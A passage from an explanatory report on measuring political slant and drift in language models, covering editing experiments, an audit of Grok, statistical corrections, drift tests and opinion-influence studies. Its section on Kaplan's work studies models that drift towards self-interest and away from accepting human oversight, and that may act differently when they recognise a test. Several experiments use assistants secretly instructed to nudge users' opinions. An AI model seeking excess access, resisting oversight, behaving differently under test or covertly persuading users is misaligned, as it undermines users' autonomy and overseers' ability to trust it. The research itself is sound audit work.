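People also ask models to improve text they have already written, and the original text can then serve as the baseline. LinkedIn offered a button that did this for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. In the editing experiment described earlier, Tsirtsis and colleagues imitated this feature by having models edit real social media posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Each post is scored from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the slant of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original's.

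Suppose a model moves a post against abortion from 0.20 to 0.30 and one in favour from 0.80 to 0.78. The changes are +0.10 and −0.02. Their average, +0.04, is the slant. The model has also pulled both posts towards the middle, which by itself would favour neither side. Sampling equal numbers of posts from each side separates the two effects.

Each post went through three versions of the instructions, five times each, so the data contain groups of related edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues handled this with a *mixed-effects model*, which in words is:

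change in score = average slant + effect of the post's side + quirk of this post + quirk of this instruction + noise

The two "quirk" terms account for some posts being easier to push than others and some instructions leading to bolder edits. Without them, the analysis would treat 15 edits of one unusual post as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

Gemma 3 12B's edits made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. For each topic, the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model's assumptions hold) excluded zero. Other models had similar patterns, except in a few cases where the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

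The scores may reflect writing style as well as opinion. Five classifiers scored each post by how closely it resembled human-written posts for and against the topic. AI editing also makes posts more polished, so if the human posts in favour of feminism were more polished than those against, better grammar alone could raise the score. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to take various ideological viewpoints when editing. The scores shifted in the expected directions, and the shift in favour of abortion weakened or reversed under conservative viewpoints. This shows that the scores respond to opinion, but it doesn't rule out an effect of style. Human ratings of the posts before and after editing would help separate the two.

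Asking a model for its opinion takes much less work than measuring slant across its outputs, but it is a poor substitute. The correlation of 0.41 mentioned earlier means that models' direct opinions statistically account for only about 17% of the variation in the slant of their edits. That correlation is also based on only about 30 data points, from five models and six topics. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.67, but results from models trained on similar data probably aren't independent.

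### Grok's explanations on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined the "Explain this post" button, which readers on the social network X can use to ask Grok for context. X has published the instructions that Grok receives, so the researchers could reproduce the feature. They requested five explanations for each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Every explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each claim was pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

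Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life posts. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38. The gap in opposition was 4 points.

This could partly reflect the posts, since Grok would have found more to confirm if the pro-life posts happened to mention more events or studies. The next experiment reduced this problem by keeping the posts the same and removing one of the four guidelines in X's instructions at a time. One guideline told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". The gap in support was 20 points larger with that guideline than without it (95% credible interval 11 to 28). Without it, neither gap was clearly different from zero.

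One sentence in the instructions therefore appears to have caused most of the slant. An auditor who tested Grok without X's instructions could have missed that slant. The posts were from 2016 and only about abortion, so the sentence might have a different effect on other subjects.

### How readers perceive AI-assisted writing

Classifier scores don't show whether human readers notice a difference. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking readers. Across three studies, 2,939 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on each person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full text. The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their view, but in the main study they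 changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

Other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem about 4 points more extreme in their opinions and 8 points more confident. The paragraphs also seemed 23 points more informative. The writers had said they would mind seeming more extreme, but they accepted the paragraphs.

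Averaging the difference between the original and edited scores, as in the editing experiment, could completely miss edits that make both sides seem more extreme. If a supporter of a proposal seems to move from 70 to 75 and an opponent from 30 to 25, the average change is zero. The AI hasn't favoured either side, but readers would think the public is more divided than it is. To detect both slant and exaggerated division, auditors need to measure the average change in score and the average change in distance from the middle of the scale.

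Telling the models to preserve the writer's stance made little difference. In a follow-up study, the exaggeration was 7.4 points without the instruction and 6.2 with it, a gap that could be due to chance. The exaggeration fell to 3.4 points when the model wrote several paragraphs and a separately trained model picked the one it predicted would distort the writer's stance least. But writers then preferred the AI's version only 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because those paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident.

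Röttger and colleagues also had 7,996 new readers rate their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph about them. On average, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than human-written ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed this least. But AI changed weak paragraphs the most, and those are easier to improve on, so the result doesn't show that exaggeration persuades people.

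### Repeated answers add little information

In the prison-sentence example, repeated answers to the same question added less information than independent ones. An auditor can work out how much less from the *intra-prompt correlation*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. If every prompt has the same number of answers, then:

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × intra-prompt correlation)

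Suppose an auditor collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 10,000 answers carry as much information as about 326 independent ones. With the SD of 0.5 from the prison-sentence example, a shift of 0.03 would be about one standard error, compared with six if all the answers were independent.

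Collecting more answers to the same prompts hardly helps. With 1,000 answers to each prompt, the auditor would have 100,000 answers worth about 333. Spreading the original 10,000 over more prompts helps a lot:

| Prompts | Answers to each | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,703 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

IssueBench has a good design for limiting the effect of correlated answers. For each issue and framing, a model answered each of 1,000 prompts five times. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, those 5,000 answers would provide as much information as about 2,270 independent answers. The audit of Grok used 15 claims about each of 78 posts. With the same correlation between claims about the same post, those 1,170 claims would provide only as much information as about 225 independent claims, which helps to explain why the credible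 interval for the gap in support was so wide.

The correction matters when auditors want to generalize from the prompts they tested to other questions people might ask, which they nearly always do. If an auditor only wants to know how a model answers those 100 prompts, the differences between prompts are not a source of error, and collecting more answers to each one does help.

### Correcting for classifier errors

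More prompts don't remove a classifier's consistent errors. Suppose a classifier looks for answers that take a side. Its *sensitivity* is the share of those answers that it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of the other answers that it correctly leaves alone. If a model takes a side in 20% of its answers, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it will flag 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22% of them. An auditor who knows both rates can recover the true share:

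true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected share of slanted answers is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20. The correction matters most when slanted answers are rare, because the classifier would flag 5% of answers even if the model never took a side.

The formula can increase the error if the classifier is better at recognising one side than the other. Suppose a model argues for a policy in 10% of its answers, argues against it in another 10%, and is neutral in the rest. The classifier never flags a neutral answer, but it detects 90% of the arguments in favour and only 60% of those against, perhaps because the arguments against are more heavily hedged. The measured rates are then 9% in favour and 6% against, a false slant of 3 points. Dividing both by the overall sensitivity of 75% gives 12% and 8%, which increases the false slant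 to 4 points. Dividing each rate by the sensitivity for its own side gives the correct 10% for both.

To estimate those rates, people have to label enough answers from each side by hand. The 500 labelled answers in IssueBench include 147 that argue against something. If a classifier caught 90% of those 147, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend about 5 points in each direction. An auditor who ignores this uncertainty will be too sure of the corrected figure.

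A grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Anthropic had GPT-5 repeat some of the grading in its 2025 test, and GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on 92% of individual judgements about even-handedness. Their results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that makes this error will overrate any model that politely evades requests. An auditor who measures a grader's error rates on one model's answers therefore can't assume the same rates for another model.

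High agreement between graders doesn't prove that their grades are accurate. In a similar exercise with human graders, Anthropic found only 85% agreement. Model graders may agree more because they apply the instructions more consistently, or because they share blind spots.

### Words that differ by chance

An auditor who doesn't know what kind of slant to expect might compare all the words in two sets of answers, such as those about state schools and those about private schools. This can reveal a slant in emphasis that no stance score would detect, but it can also produce false findings. If an auditor tests 10,000 words at the usual 5% level, about 500 will seem to differ even if the model treats both subjects identically.

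Stricter tests for each word reduce that problem, but another one affects any measure that adds up the differences. If a phrase is equally likely to appear in either set and appears ten times in all, chance will typically split it about six to four. If it appears only once, it falls in only one set and looks perfectly distinctive. These differences don't cancel out, because the measure counts a phrase as distinctive whichever set it appears in more often. The total will therefore be above zero even when the sets don't really differ, and this *finite-sample bias* is largest when there are many rare phrases.

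*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Matt Taddy, 2019) measures partisanship in US congressional speeches from 1873 to 2016 by how easily an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Standard methods suggested a substantial difference between the parties even when the researchers assigned party labels to speakers at random. After correcting for this bias, they found that partisanship had been low and fairly steady for more than a century, then rose sharply in the early 1990s.

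One remedy is to find the distinctive phrases in half of the data and test them on the other half. Suppose both sets of answers come from the same model and every phrase appears ten times. Someone who uses the counts to guess which set a phrase came from will be right about 62% of the time on the answers that were counted, but only 50% of the time on new ones. Another remedy is to shuffle the labels, as in the study of Congress, and see how large a difference chance produces.

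In an audit of a language model, both remedies have to keep all the answers to a prompt together. If a prompt mentions school uniforms, most of its answers will too. If those answers were split between the two halves of the data, "uniform" would pass the test on new data because of the prompt's wording, even if the model treated the two kinds of school the same way.

### Should common questions count for more?

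IssueBench took its issues from real conversations but weighted all 212 equally. Anthropic also weighted its 1,350 pairs equally, and suggested that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. Another option is to weight each prompt by how often people send similar prompts.

Suppose a model's stance scores show a slant of 0.4 on gun control, which comes up in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a slant of 0.02 on whether to take a better-paid job, which comes up in 500 of every 10,000. If the topics are weighted equally, the gun control slant counts 20 times as much as the job slant, but if they are weighted by how often they come up, the job slant counts 25 times as much as the gun control slant (500 × 0.02 = 10, against 1 × 0.4 = 0.4). Weighting by frequency is more relevant to whether a model might shift worldviews because it accounts for how often people are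 exposed to each slant.

OpenAI applied its grader to a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, though. If 0.5% of ChatGPT's responses were political, about the same share as in Claude's US conversations, 0.01% of all responses could be as much as 2% of the political ones. The grader also judged each response separately, so the estimate would leave out any slant too slight to recognise in a single answer.

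Weighting by use can also hide slant. Answers that favour one party on taxes and the other on immigration could average to zero, even though people who ask only about taxes would always get the first slant. Questions about voting are rare for most of the year and common just before an election, so weights measured in spring could be badly wrong for an autumn election.

Unequal weights also make an audit less precise. If one prompt out of 100 carries half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the audit is only about as precise as one with four equally weighted prompts. An auditor can avoid this by writing many different prompts for common subjects instead of giving a few prompts a large weight. Rare subjects with high stakes, such as how to vote, need extra prompts too. If the auditor publishes the results for each subject separately, other people can apply their own weights.

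## How can an auditor tell that the slant has changed between model versions?

People who disagree about the right baseline will disagree about whether a model is slanted. *Drift*, a change in a model's slant over time or between versions, is easier to establish because the earlier version serves as the baseline. Someone who thinks a model should give both sides of the abortion debate equal space and someone who thinks it should follow public opinion can still agree that the new version gives one side more space than the old version did.

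The auditor can also give both versions the same prompts, which removes the noise from differences between prompts. In the earlier example, 10,000 answers to 100 prompts gave an average only as precise as one from about 326 independent answers. The standard error of the difference between two versions' average stance scores would be about 0.04 if they answered different sets of 100 prompts, but about 0.006 if they answered the same 100 and each prompt affected both versions equally.

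A grader's errors also cancel out if it makes the same ones on both versions. But if the new version hedges more and the grader often misses hedged arguments, it will count fewer one-sided answers even if their number hasn't changed.

Drift can be an improvement, as when a slanted model becomes neutral. A model can also keep the same strong slant in every version and show no drift.

### Betting on a difference

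Auditors want to check results as they come in, but repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test raise the chance of a false alarm. If the slant hasn't changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the auditor runs it once. If the auditor runs it on all the answers so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 19%.

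Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. They had two users in mind: a company that keeps training a model after evaluating it, and a regulator who has certified a model and can only send it prompts. The test starts with a stake of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. A small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier rounds, fixes a bet on how the two versions' next scores will differ.
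2. The auditor puts the same prompt to both versions and scores each answer from 0 to 1.
3. The stake grows if the bet was right and shrinks if it was wrong.
4. If the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate the auditor will accept, the auditor concludes that the model has changed. For a rate of 5%, the stake has to reach 20.

The rule for updating the stake is:

new stake = old stake × (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) ÷ e^ε

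Here φ is the function the network has learned. Its values stay between −½ and ½, so the stake cannot become negative. The tolerance, ε, is zero if the auditor wants to detect any change.

This worked example uses a fixed bet in place of the network. Suppose answers about prison sentences are scored so that 0.5 is balanced and higher scores favour longer sentences. The auditor bets that the new version will score higher than the old one, and each round multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.8 × (new score − old score).

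| Prompt | Old version's score | New version's score | Multiplier | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 1.29 |

If the new version scores 0.05 higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 110 prompts. If the shift were only 0.01, reaching 20 would take about 2,400 prompts, even if the bet size were optimal for that shift.

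The auditor can check the stake after every prompt because the bets are fair when nothing has changed. Each round's multiplier then averages 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so a stake that starts at 1 still averages 1 whenever the auditor stops. If the auditor stops when the stake reaches 20, the average final stake is at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20. Since that average can't exceed 1, the chance is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks.

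Almost any retraining changes a model slightly, so an auditor may want to ignore small differences. A tolerance ε above zero makes every multiplier a little smaller, and the stake is expected to grow only if the versions differ by more than ε. In the example, a tolerance of 0.02 would raise the typical number of prompts from about 110 to about 470.

Richter and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on a change the auditor already accepts, such as the effect of making the same model's answers more or less random. This is difficult because, for some models, the estimated distance from the original kept rising as the researchers added data, until the data ran out. A tolerance estimated from a few thousand answers therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of change.

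The researchers tried the test on toxic language, using three small open models whose safety training they had removed in stages. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also trained Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its answers became more toxic each time. One of these versions was more toxic than a version trained to refuse fewer requests, so an auditor can't assume that an update affects only what the developer meant to change.

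An alarm means that the distribution of scores has changed, which could happen without a shift to either side. For example, a version that argued more strongly both for and against longer sentences could set it off, so the auditor still has to check the average difference. The test can also miss a change that appears only in rare circumstances, and it needs a score for whatever the auditor wants to monitor.

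*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test that doesn't need such a score. The auditor collects a set number of answers to a prompt from each version, then compares how similar in meaning the old version's answers are to each other with how similar they are to the new version's. Shuffling the answers between the versions many times shows how large a difference chance would produce. The test can detect a change that nobody thought to score, but it can't show what the change was. Unlike the betting test, it isn't reliable if the auditor keeps adding answers until a difference appears.

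### How small a drift can a test detect?

A report that a model hasn't changed means little unless the auditor knows how large a change the test could have missed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calibrates the test as an engineer would calibrate a laboratory scale, by weighing the same thing twice and then weighing known amounts. Kaplan studied dispositions such as self-interest (whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task requires) and acceptance of human oversight, but the same procedure would work for a slant.

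Each of these two dispositions had 30 questions in six wordings. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan always compared the results with the same model trained only on correct answers, since any additional training can change a model.

Every model answered every question twice. The models hadn't changed between runs, but their two sets of answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. An auditor who ran each of two versions once and found a gap of that size would have no reason to think the model had changed.

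Kaplan defined the smallest detectable drift as the change that the test would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned step by step before answering, because the model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little. The smallest detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better grader would hardly help, because the grader caused only 2% to 16% of the noise and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers.

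Moving a model to a different server also changed its results by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. Kaplan could avoid this by running both versions on one server, but an outside auditor of a commercial model usually can't.

### One score can hide a change

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a smaller trial that covered seven dispositions. In that trial, training on harmful advice worsened self-interest by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. The overall share of desired answers fell by only 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so a developer who looked only at that number would have reported no detectable drift.

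The 18-point drop was probably an overestimate, since Kaplan chose self-interest partly because it had changed so much. With new questions, the drop was 12 points. That is still substantial, yet the average over seven dispositions barely showed it.

A single score for political slant has the same weakness, because a new version's slant could change only on immigration. Auditors should test each subject separately and correct for the number of tests, as they do when comparing many words.

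### Reasoning settings and recognisable tests

Whether an auditor sees any drift can depend on how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained one version of Qwen on a set in which three quarters of the answers were harmful. With reasoning on, it was about 1 point worse on self-interest than the version trained on correct answers, too little to detect, but with reasoning off it was 30 points worse. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning, a few short paragraphs at most, hid most of the drift.

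The cause is unclear. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. Nobody has shown that a political slant would follow the same pattern. But businesses often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so an auditor should test the model with reasoning on and off.

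A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Two other models rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The questions that looked most like tests didn't show less drift than the others, which is mildly reassuring. But the tested models had not learned to hide anything, so an auditor can infer little from this result about a model that had. Prompts from real conversations are harder to recognise as tests and better reflect what users receive.

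### Having a model propose the differences

All of these tests except the one by Rauba and colleagues require the auditor to decide what to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, instead have a language model suggest what has changed. They sort prompts into groups by subject and collect answers from the model before and after a modification. For each group, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each version and describes in plain language how they differ.

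A fluent description of a difference may be wrong, so Pope and colleagues test it on prompts that GPT-5 has not seen. A second model receives the description and one new answer, without being told which version wrote the answer, and rates how well the answer fits each version. They keep the description if these ratings separate the versions better than chance, after a correction that should limit false findings to about 5% of the descriptions kept. All answers to a prompt stay on the same side of the split between seen and unseen prompts, as in the word comparisons described earlier.

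One experiment compared a Llama model before and after an edit to ten facts, one of which changed a man's place of death to Tirana, Albania. A standard set of yes-or-no questions about 135 traits and opinions showed almost no change. But according to the surviving descriptions, the edited model often digressed to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also seemed more willing to justify harm and deception. An auditor drawing up a list of political issues to test would have had no reason to include Albania.

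Many of the proposed differences fail the test. The table adds up the results from three sets of prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Differences proposed | Survived | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 200 | 146 | 27% |
| Editing ten facts | 200 | 91 | 55% |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 200 | 11 | 95% |

The high failure rate for the Harry Potter model is a good sign, because that change was meant to be narrow and the method didn't produce false reports of side effects. But a description can also fail when the difference is real but too small to detect. Descriptions often combine several differences, so one can pass even when only some of them are real.

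The results also depend on the prompts. Nearly all the surviving descriptions of the Harry Potter model came from prompts that asked it to finish sentences from Wikipedia, and none came from statements about personality and opinions. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt a particular belief or trait, then looked for it using prompts about other subjects. An instruction to believe in Confucianism showed up in 87% of the prompt groups, but an instruction to support gun rights in only 46%. An auditor could therefore miss a slant on guns unless some of the prompts are about guns or closely related subjects.

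### Audits expire

An audit describes the model as it was on the day of testing, and the provider can later change that model without changing its name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. One of the models was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, whose name includes a date to mark it as a fixed version. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and September 2026.

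The pattern of bias had changed. The model's preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, but the experiment used only 36 founder names, too few to firmly establish any individual change. The records from 2025 also don't show which model answered, so OpenAI may have changed the model or only how it ran.

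Facchini could not retest the other three models from 2025 in the same way. Their providers had retired two of them, and the third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash, and disclosed the switch in a changelog on its website. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice that they would retire a model, although their policies promised six. Facchini argues that a change of model should trigger a new audit, and that every response should state which version produced it.

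A successor can also show the same bias in a different decision. Among the founders that DeepSeek's 2025 model chose to fund, those from elite universities received about €30,000 more than the others. With its successor a year later, that gap was only about €9,000, but the gap in the chance of getting any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

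### Why each version needs a fixed reference

An auditor who compares each version only with the previous one can miss a slow change. Suppose every release moves a model's answers half a point in the same direction, and the auditor's test detects a 3-point change 80% of the time. The test will flag a half-point change about 8% of the time, barely above the 5% rate when nothing has changed. After 12 releases the total change is 6 points, which a comparison with the original version would almost certainly detect. Tolerating a set amount of change between versions makes the problem worse, because every release can move the answers by that full amount.

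The choice of reference date can determine whether an auditor detects a change. In Facchini's data, gpt-4.1's results showed no detectable change five weeks after the September 2026 test, but the comparison with 2025 showed that the model had changed. The shift could have been gradual, or it could have come entirely from one update earlier in the year.

Providers retire models, so the fixed reference usually has to be an archive of the original version's answers. The auditor should keep the full text, prompts and settings so that one grader can score the old and new answers together. Old scores alone are not enough, because the grader may have changed too. The archive should also cover subjects that nobody is worried about yet, since a retired model can't answer new questions.

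Some differences from an old reference will be legitimate; if burglary falls, for example, a model's answers about burglary should change. Comparing neighbouring versions still helps an auditor find which release caused a change. The auditor can also run the same prompts each time on an open model stored on their own computer. If that model's results change too, something in the auditor's set-up has probably changed.

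## Does slanted output change what people believe in ordinary use?

Showing whether a model's slant changes what people believe requires a study of people, because an audit measures only the slant. Several experiments have tested this with writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence as someone types it.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. They could accept its text word by word or ignore it. Half of these writers had an assistant secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for society, and the other half had one instructed to argue that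 it is bad.

Judges rated the essays sentence by sentence. People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

The assistant's slant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 SD, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 SD in the opposite direction. The comparison group had no assistant, but the two assistants differed only in their slant, which suggests that the slant caused these opposite shifts, not simply having an assistant.

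Paid participants might also accept suggestions just to finish sooner. Participants who wrote quickly followed the assistant more closely, but its effect on the essays was still 0.34 SD among those who took four to six minutes. Most participants wrote most of their sentences themselves.

Few writers noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. These figures would be more informative if some people had rated a neutral assistant, since a few people will call almost any suggestions unbalanced.

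*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured the tests, some wrote alone, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone. The people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who had only written. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift.

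About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes also shifted. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people who reject every suggestion may differ from other writers, perhaps by holding firmer views.

The second experiment fixed a weakness of the earlier ones, which had not measured people's opinions beforehand. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while those who wrote alone did not move.

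The researchers also warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

Other studies of warnings have had mixed results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as justified, but not how much it influenced them. But Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short lesson about AI helped protect people against political persuasion by a chatbot. A warning may work better when people can recognise an attempt to persuade them, which is harder when the AI makes its argument by completing their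 own sentence.

### How suggestions enter people's thinking

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens through interviews with 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewers replayed each session and asked what the person had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. The paper also analyses 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

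The interviews suggest a sequence of three steps. Someone pauses to think, a suggestion appears within a second or two, and they stop composing to read it. They check whether they agree with it, which takes less effort than thinking of their own point. If they accept it, they adjust the wording and add examples from their own life, but usually keep the main idea. People who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a reply to it, so it still determined their subject.

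People readily agreed with suggestions. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". A writer can judge every suggestion fairly and still miss the slant, as a per-output classifier can, because neither sees the suggestions the assistant didn't make. People still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything.

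The session records fit this account. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. When the assistant had suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in the text writers typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

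Some of that link must reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun. Someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The random assignment of assistants gives better evidence that the suggestions influenced the writing. People given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people given the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family.

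This evidence doesn't establish why attitudes changed. Williams-Ceci described three possible explanations to Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may infer their opinions from what they have written, as they would infer someone else's. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The first two require people to express the slanted view themselves, which someone who only reads a chatbot's answer doesn't do. If either is the main cause, the co-writing results will overstate the effect of slanted answers on readers.

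### An eight-week field experiment

The co-writing experiments exposed everyone to a strong slant on the subject they were writing about, then measured their opinions within minutes. In ordinary use, people choose their own subjects and may never raise the one on which a model is slanted. Velez and colleagues designed their experiment, which ran from June to October 2026, to include that possibility.

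The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants could import their preferences from the AI they already used. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid them to do everyday tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

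The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- 1,422 people had an assistant that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work.
- 1,106 people had the same assistant without that instruction.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

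When a conversation turned to something like jobs, money or taxes, the assistant could mention UBI in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. These quiet arguments opposed the view of UBI that the person had started with. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, on any subject.

The researchers chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. It has supporters in both parties, few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up naturally in everyday conversations about work and money. Both models that ran the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, could also argue well about it. In a separate survey experiment, a single open conversation shifted people's views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

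After eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about universal basic income (UBI). The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, and all the changes are towards the side the assistant argued for.

| | Eight weeks of quiet arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
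| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the impression that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the quiet arguments runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD. The effect is barely significant on the one-sided test the researchers preregistered (p = 0.025). The upper end of the interval is more informative, because even 0.069 SD is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

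### Why the quiet arguments did so little

Most conversations gave the assistant no chance to mention UBI, and it did so in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all three groups. Even then, UBI never came up for 40% of the treated group.

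The intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD therefore understates the effect on the people who did receive an argument. Some mentions did not include an argument for the intended side, so the researchers counted only conversations in which the assistant argued that side. Being in the treated group raised the chance of having at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people it reached in this way, its effect on them is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or 0.068 SD when calculated from unrounded figures (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.136).

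That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missing openings therefore explain a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between the two kinds of persuasion. The remaining factor of five must come from the arguments or from the time that passed before the survey.

The arguments were slight. In a typical conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it came to 54 words. People who received any argument for the intended side had about 2.7 such conversations on average over the eight weeks, so they read roughly 150 words in sentences naming UBI, fewer than the 212 in one open conversation.

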